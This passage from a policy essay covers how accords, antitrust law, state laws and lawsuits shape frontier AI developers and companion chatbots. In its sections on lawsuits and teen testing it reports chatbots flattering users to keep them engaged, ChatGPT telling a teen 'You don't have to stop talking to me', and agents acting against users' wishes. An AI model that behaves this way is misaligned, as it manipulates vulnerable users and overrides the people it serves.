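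Such agreements would also need a penalty for developers that break them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass a developer but can't fine it or stop a training run. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, METR has no insurer or regulator to act on what it finds.

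### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary pledge.

The accord relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A safety team is meant to catch problems first, an outside auditor to find what the team has missed, and directors to make managers respond. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets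 deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

The deadlines make the Accord more definite than most pledges, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the early contracts may not meet them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

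Nvidia's signature is the most interesting because developers train most of their models on its chips. A company that failed an audit would face a real consequence if Nvidia refused to supply it. The Accord doesn't include such a request, and Nvidia would lose sales by refusing.

The Accord could still prepare the way for a stronger agreement, in which companies promise to slow down. That promise would be easier to verify if the companies already had auditors and common standards for internal controls.

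### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic went further without waiting for its rivals. It said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

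The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 30% faster than the old one did. Waiting 14 days to use it would set them back about three days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the same wait would set them back nearly 13 days. A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little now but would slow it more if self-improvement accelerated. Anthropic could use at most 26 successive generations a year, each helping to build the next, however good the models became.

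Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six generations a year. The Straits Times attributes the gap between his advice and his company's practice to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic could close that gap at little risk by promising to wait 60 days once its main rivals promised the same. Evaluators already inside the company could check whether it was waiting.

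Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. But one morning's price is weak evidence, because the shares had been volatile since their first sale and may have risen for other reasons.

Hours later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

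OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what a working agreement needs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that it has no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government, whereas Amodei wants a government agency that can stop a training run. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since a threshold can become a limit once somebody sets a number and measures it. But the limits are to be "evolving", and an agreement does little to restrain companies that can move a threshold whenever they reach it.

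### Why competition law gets in the way

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to stop rivals from making agreements that leave customers worse off. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that break it can owe three times the damage they cause. If OpenAI and Google agreed not to offer a feature that millions of people want, their agreement would reduce customers' choice.

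Good motives are a poor defence for rivals who agree not to compete. American engineers once had a professional code that barred them from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since agreements about safety can also make products worse. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it.

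Developers can already work together to publish safety research, share methods for testing models, warn each other about attacks and lobby for a law. Congress has reduced the legal risks of joint research and of setting technical standards, and in 2015 it protected companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The legal danger begins when rivals agree on how much computing power to use, when to release a model or which features to leave out.

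Conditional commitments can raise antitrust concerns even when a company publishes them alone, because "we will hold back if you do" resembles an offer to rivals. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to suggest terms for ending a price war. A promise about bioweapons filters is very different from a promise about prices, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review it before publication.

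Amodei wants a narrow waiver for safety discussions. According to Constantin, he wrote that governments should only permit the talks and need not take part. Gold reported in September that senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would exempt some cooperation on AI safety. An exemption would change more if it covered agreements to limit development as well as the exchange of information, much of which is already lawful.

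Lawyers and economists disagree about whether developers need special protection from antitrust law to cooperate on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already recognise narrow, genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needed special protection. Existing law may well allow a carefully designed agreement, but companies would know for certain only after being sued, and a general counsel who expects triple damages will often advise against joining.

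The European Commission used to tell companies in advance whether an agreement between rivals was legal. In 1999, it approved an agreement among nearly all sellers of washing machines to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models, because the energy savings and lower pollution outweighed the loss of choice. This is one of the closest precedents for rivals agreeing to withhold a product.

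Europe abolished such individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it, though the Commission can still offer informal guidance on new questions. Constantin notes that the Commission's later "soft safe harbour" for standards agreed among competitors covers only sustainability. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An American exemption wouldn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic from a competition case in Europe about products they sell there.

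### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The general worry is that companies allowed to discuss their research speed in private can also learn about each other's prices, products and hiring. If they agree to advance at the same rate, the company in front stays in front, and a newcomer may face safety requirements that the leaders wrote for themselves.

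Amodei's position adds to the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Karpf accepts that competition pushes companies towards harm, but doubts that anyone can rely on them to restrain themselves, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. A leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress gave critics more evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than a rival proposal and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

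Supporters can answer that the danger of collusion is a reason to make the exemption narrow, since without one the race continues. The effect on competition also depends on the form of the limit. A speed limit preserves the leader's advantage, but a ceiling that no company may pass without proven safeguards lets others catch up while the leader waits. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds of this kind, run by a qualified agency, to limits on computing power. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would also spare most start-ups.

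The critics are right about private talks, and Amodei's suggestion that governments need only give permission is the weakest part of his request. American law already has a better procedure. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve voluntary agreements among competitors and supervise their meetings, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. It used this procedure in 2020 to let rival companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI version could require that officials attend every meeting, that each agreement be published, and that it expire unless the government renews it. Developers that sincerely want to slow down would lose little under these conditions.

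### Developers outside the deal

An agreement among American companies would not bind developers in China. It would also do little to control open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run or alter them. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

How much damage outsiders do depends on the agreement's aim. If members withhold a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, one equally capable open model makes that help available anyway. If they slow down because nobody knows how to control the most capable systems, an outsider cannot create the same danger until its own systems are as capable.

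Suppose the companies outside an agreement are six months behind its members and advancing at the same pace. If the members slow down, the outsiders will eventually catch up, but more slowly if part of their progress comes from copying the members' work.

| Members' speed, compared with normal | Months until outsiders catch up if they work independently | Months if half their progress comes from copying |
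|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 | 48 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a moderate slowdown can last a year or more before it uses up a six-month lead. They support Amodei's remark that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. A full stop would use up the lead in six months if the outsiders worked independently.

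A longer agreement would need China. According to ABC News, Amodei considers several levels of international agreement possible. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Amodei compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, because inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, while a training run can look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

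The two governments have begun with a smaller step, a new hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. These restrictions may preserve the lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but they give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that the United States talks about safety in order to stay ahead.

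### What an agreement on companions would look like

The 2026 plans address risks from the most capable models, such as the loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption listed in Amodei's September essay. None is designed to limit flattery or companionship. A company could hire its auditors under the Accord, wait 14 days before using each new model in research, and still release a chatbot that pressures teenagers to keep chatting.

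An agreement on such features would be easier to check than a limit on research, because the evidence is in the product. Developers could promise that their chatbots won't engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or use guilt to keep anyone talking. Testers using teenagers' accounts could check for violations every week. Flattery has to be measured rather than banned, but Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models suggests that a common test with a published maximum score is feasible.

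Video games offer an encouraging precedent. After Senate hearings, the American industry created a ratings board in 1994, and large shops gradually began to enforce its age ratings. In undercover tests by the Federal Trade Commission, the share of unaccompanied children who could buy a game rated 17 and over fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2012. Publishers went on selling violent games to adults. Apple's and Google's app stores could play the role that shops did, by raising the age rating of a companion chatbot that failed safety tests or by removing it. Small companion apps would then have to comply even if they never joined the agreement, though people could still run an open-weight model at home. Google has a chatbot that competes with these apps, so someone else should run the tests.

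An agreement that also limited what adults could have would face more legal trouble. American broadcasters had a voluntary code that limited how much advertising they showed. The Justice Department sued in 1979 because the limits reduced the supply of advertising time, and the broadcasters abandoned the code after a judge ruled against part of it in 1982. A joint ban on erotica or affectionate companions for adults could meet the same objection, and it would take away something many customers want, whereas most viewers presumably liked the limits on advertising. Developers could more safely agree to publish the results of a common test for flattery and dependence, and let each company decide what to sell.

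## How law and liability change the incentive

When a company gives up a feature voluntarily, its rivals can still sell it, but a law can bind them all. If legislators ban the feature, no rival can use it to take customers, so s falls. If they let regulators fine any company that ships it, or let injured users sue, h rises. Lawsuits can raise h even without a new law, because judges can apply existing product liability and false advertising law to chatbots.

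### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-firm game, a firm earns 10 more by shipping the companion feature than by withholding it, whatever its rival does. A penalty reverses that choice once its expected value, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeds 10. With an expected penalty of 15, the earnings become:

| | Rival withholds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Firm withholds | 50 / 50 | 30 / 45 |
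| Firm ships | 45 / 30 | 25 / 25 |

Each firm now does better by withholding the feature, so both earn 50 instead of 40 and neither pays the penalty. How large the penalty must be depends on how likely a firm is to pay it.

| Chance of having to pay | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 1% | 1,000 |

If the chance of a penalty is 5%, the penalty must exceed 200 to deter a firm from shipping for one round. That is four times what a firm earns in a round when both hold back. A firm that sells the feature for 12 rounds before a court rules has gained 120, so a single penalty at the same odds would have to exceed 2,400. Penalties for each day or each injured user avoid this problem because they grow with sales. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a start-up with little money may ignore a fine that would worry OpenAI.

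Goedecke, a programmer, made an informal version of this argument in *The case for regulating AI companions* (2025). Goedecke thought that products which ensnare users emotionally were so profitable that a large AI company "simply can't avoid going down this path" unless governments stepped in. Goedecke also guessed that OpenAI would not leave the market to xAI if the companions in xAI's chatbot, Grok, sold well. A few months later, OpenAI announced erotica for adults but then shelved it, probably partly because of the lawsuits it was facing.

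### Rules for companion chatbots

| Law or proposal | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | A protocol for users who mention suicide; notice that the chatbot is AI; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | A protocol for users who mention suicide; notice at least every three hours that no human is replying | In force since November 2025 |
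| European Union's AI Act | No manipulation, or exploitation of someone's age or disability, that causes significant harm | These bans have applied since February 2025 |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | A break reminder after two hours; a human takes over if a user talks of suicide; guardians' consent for minors | Published for comment in December 2025 |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all users | Introduced in October 2025 |

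California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. An injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 users could each show an injury, damages would total at least $100 million. New York's penalty is much weaker. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which is roughly OpenAI's hourly revenue.

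Neither state forbids chatbots to flatter people or encourage them to depend on the chatbot. An early version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting and would have required outside audits, but legislators removed both provisions. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for the bill. Common Sense Media withdrew its support because of the late changes. It preferred AB 1064, which would have barred children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

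So the part that would have driven users away failed. The surviving requirements are mostly notices and crisis procedures, which a company can add without making its chatbot less attractive. Much of the complaint about paternalism also doesn't apply, since adults in California and New York can still use whatever companion they like. A stricter rule for children raises a different problem, because a company must first find out which users are children, and that may mean asking adults for identification too.

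European law goes further, at least as written. A company that breaks the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. But a regulator would first have to show that the manipulation caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Older privacy law has been easier to use. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to check users' ages.

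China's draft rules address dependence most directly. They would bar providers from designing a service to addict users or replace their social lives. Chinese companies that sell companions at home may therefore face stricter rules than Californian companies do, which weakens the common objection that American regulation will let Chinese rivals take the market.

The GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act have sponsors from both parties in Congress. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

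Evidence that companies comply is thin, partly because their first annual reports under SB 243 aren't due until July 2027. The most useful test is in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026). Testers using accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area sent nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT's new teen mode and saw two break reminders, neither of them during three-hour sessions split among several chats. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the sessions barely reached three hours and its lawyers could dispute whether separate chats count as one continuing interaction, or whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot at all. But a teenager can evidently use it for about three hours without seeing the reminders that legislators intended.

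### The wrongful-death suits

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had refused to release the two men's chatbot in 2021 and later rehired them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product.

Garcia's case never reached a jury, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A secret settlement compensates a family but does less to deter other companies, which can't tell how much they would have to pay. It also leaves the legal questions undecided for the next case.

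The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out an unsafe version of ChatGPT to beat its rivals. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

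Causation is hard to prove in these cases because many of the people most at risk from a chatbot were already unwell. Much also depends on whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product or a service. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A single ruling against OpenAI on this point would raise the chance of having to pay damages in every similar case. In the EU, a directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and allows damages for medically recognised psychological harm.

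In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge. By December there were 33. The cases are moving slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team nearly a year after the Raines sued. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the Raines sued, so any verdict on GPT-4o will come long after the model became outdated.

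State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They also complain about agents that commit computer crimes or act against a user's wishes, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Consumer-protection law may therefore apply to both sycophantic models and autonomous agents before any legislature writes rules for them.

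A company that breaks its safety promises risks a deception claim. That risk should discourage hollow announcements, though it could also lead companies to announce less.

These suits may also change how companies handle internal objections. A suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", according to Fortune (2025). If a jury believes a claim like that, a memo that failed to stop a launch can help the plaintiff win in court several years later. Managers who understand this have reason both to take written warnings seriously and to prefer that employees not put them in writing.

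### What Meta agreed to

The largest settlement so far concerns social media. In 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about the harm to children. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge quickly approved the deal.

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. The $18 billion reported in some headlines includes a separate agreement with Texas. Spread over ten years, the minimum is $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

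The product changes may matter more. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and offer them a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts.

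Part of the agreement takes effect only if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms. The daily limit would then fall to one hour on each platform, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta would owe the rest of the money. The states thus asked less of Meta while its rivals could still take its teenage users. Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits too (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*), although their acceptance of the terms could cost it almost $5 billion more. A firm trapped by competition would behave this way, because it would gain from a rule that bound everyone. But Meta may just have wanted its competitors to share the bad publicity.

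*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes gaps in the settlement. Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as someone keeps scrolling. An independent auditor will have access to the company's staff and data and can report problems to the states, but the public probably won't see the reports. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, nevertheless called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works".

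The settlement terms also face a constitutional objection. American courts treat much of what a platform shows its users as protected speech, and Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that critics worry some of the terms would not have survived if a law or court order had imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions that a legislature couldn't force on it, which makes lawsuits powerful. It also lets attorneys general obtain in private negotiation what legislators may not enact, which should bother even people who like the result. Rules about sexual content are probably more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court in 2025 upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages.

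### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

On the day Garcia filed the first lawsuit against it, Character.AI announced pop-up referrals to a suicide hotline and reminders about time spent on the app. After a second suit in December 2024, it described a separate model for teenagers. Teenagers could still talk to a character for as long as they wanted, which was the app's main attraction.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. By then it faced several lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change.

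This is the strongest example of legal pressure leading a company to remove a feature that users loved. Character.AI had repeatedly made smaller concessions before several threats arrived together, so nobody can say which threat was decisive. The sacrifice was real but limited, since by the company's account minors made up less than a tenth of its users. Character.AI was also a small company facing several wrongful-death suits, and it had to consider whether it could survive losing one.

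Character.AI's rivals did not have to copy its restriction on teenagers. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok, it found that xAI's chatbot did a poor job of identifying users under 18, had weak safeguards and offered AI companions. A teenager shut out of Character.AI could find something similar from a frontier developer with far more money. Some teenagers would also have lied about their age and stayed on Character.AI. The restriction still does some good, because children use a product less when they have to look for it than when they find it on their phones. But both workarounds are reasons to apply the same rule to every seller.

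### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's changes also followed legal events closely. On the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In September 2025, it announced parental controls and a different experience for users under 18. This came days after the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry, though OpenAI had mentioned such plans earlier, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the day Meta's trial opened, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since such a launch takes months to prepare.

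ChatGPT for Teens is a group of settings, filters and features that OpenAI applies to accounts whose owners say they are 13 to 17 or seem to be. Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts that summer, so it could run the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a referral to some kind of help.

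| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Reviewers thought the advice was often good, and in some areas better than before. For example, the chatbot refused to give a minimum calorie count to a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder. But it had almost stopped asking teenagers questions such as whether they were safe at that moment.

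Parental alerts did worse. The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI said that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, and added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

ChatGPT reliably refused romantic and sexual role-play, as it had before the launch, but it still talked like a friend. When a tester's persona said that other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", in almost the same exchange as in July. During a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked the user to compare two responses and choose the better one, so OpenAI was collecting preference data from what looked like a 13-year-old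 in a mental-health crisis.

Age estimation failed too. Testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds and, over a week, sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into teen mode.

Common Sense Media's test has weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings may not explain all the differences. Common Sense Media did not measure how often its reviewers agreed, and it campaigns for stricter laws. But it credits OpenAI where the protections worked, and several failures, such as the missing alerts, don't depend on anyone's judgement. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new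 version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

Legal pressure seems to have changed what OpenAI offered parents faster than it changed the chatbot's behaviour. A ban on sexual role-play is easy to test, and failing to enforce it would be disastrous in a jury trial. Warmth towards a lonely teenager is harder to define, and it keeps people using the product. Character.AI's rule was cruder, but outsiders could check it by opening an account as a minor. Regulators who want a similarly checkable rule for OpenAI would have to set a measurable standard, such as an alert within a fixed time after an explicit mention of suicide, and test it themselves.

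Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that by releasing a teen version, OpenAI admits it knows how to make its chatbot less addictive and chooses not to do so for adults because attachment is profitable. The profit motive is plausible. But many adults want a chatbot with some personality, as the anger over GPT-5 showed, and it would be hard to defend a court or legislature imposing a 14-year-old's settings on them. OpenAI could let any adult turn on the teen settings, which would cost it little and show how many people want them.

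### State laws for frontier developers

Another group of state laws deals with catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

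California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If following its framework properly delayed a model by a week and cost 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose nearly $10 million. Even if California were certain to catch a violation, a single $1 million fine would be about a tenth of what the company gained by rushing.

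The fine is therefore a poor measure of these laws' effect. They turn a published promise into a legal duty, so a company that quietly ignores its framework risks an investigation as well as criticism. Whistleblower protection makes violations more likely to be discovered, and an incident report can become evidence in a much larger lawsuit. An official finding that a publicly traded company misled people about safety could cost it far more than $1 million. A developer can still rewrite its framework to escape a promise, but it has to publish the change and its reasons.

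These laws barely cover the features that users reward. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition leaves out flattery and dependence, as do most companies' own frameworks, and it also leaves out an agent that deletes a customer's files. SB 53 covers agents mainly when they might cause a disaster or escape their developer's control, so a company could obey all three laws and still remove every permission request from its products.

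### Who shaped these laws

In 2024, advocates backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure. The youth group Encode was among its sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed it.

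The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the industry lobbied heavily, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the fines and removed the prohibition. Removing the prohibition mattered more, because OpenAI would earn $30 million in a little over five hours, but a rule against releasing a model could have stopped it from earning anything from that model.

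Advocates had more success protecting states' right to pass AI laws at all. In July 2025, after child-safety groups and many state officials objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the national standard he requested from Congress would not override state child-safety laws. Opponents of regulation have been least willing to fight laws that protect children.

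In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported all three state laws and defends their modest aims. Amodei argues that when the risks were still unclear, detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so it made sense to require disclosure and use what governments learned to write better laws. Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough and proposes mandatory outside testing for the most powerful models, modeled on aircraft safety, with government power to block a release.

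A power to block is much closer to the rule that would change the two-firm game, because no developer would lose customers by waiting for approval if its rivals had to pass the same test. But Amodei limits this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those worse, so it would again not cover flattery or companionship.

Critics suspect that established companies like such rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold largely addresses this concern for start-ups. The concern is more reasonable among large developers, since Anthropic had already published a framework and would spend little to comply with a law that requires one. But by modelling a law on the most careful company's practices, legislators can also stop competitors from undercutting that company. It matters more whether the law requires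 anything its corporate supporters weren't already doing, and the state laws mostly don't, apart from Illinois's audits.

Officials who can block a model's release could use that power to punish its developer. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and withholding approval for a model would be an easier punishment. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism. A fixed list of tests, published reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would provide some protection.

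The hardest objection to answer is that legislation takes too long. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and by then developers will have replaced today's models several times. Amodei believes that even governments' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. Legislators can reduce the delay by writing general duties into law and letting an agency update the tests, though a flexible agency is also easier to lobby.

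Foreign competition matters much more when a regulator can block a release than when the law only requires disclosure. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and gives a Chinese developer almost no advantage, but a six-month wait for approval could use up much of an American lead. Release rules can limit that loss by letting a company continue its research while testers examine the finished model. The rules would then slow competition for customers more than competition for capability, and foreign companies selling in the United States would have to take the same tests.
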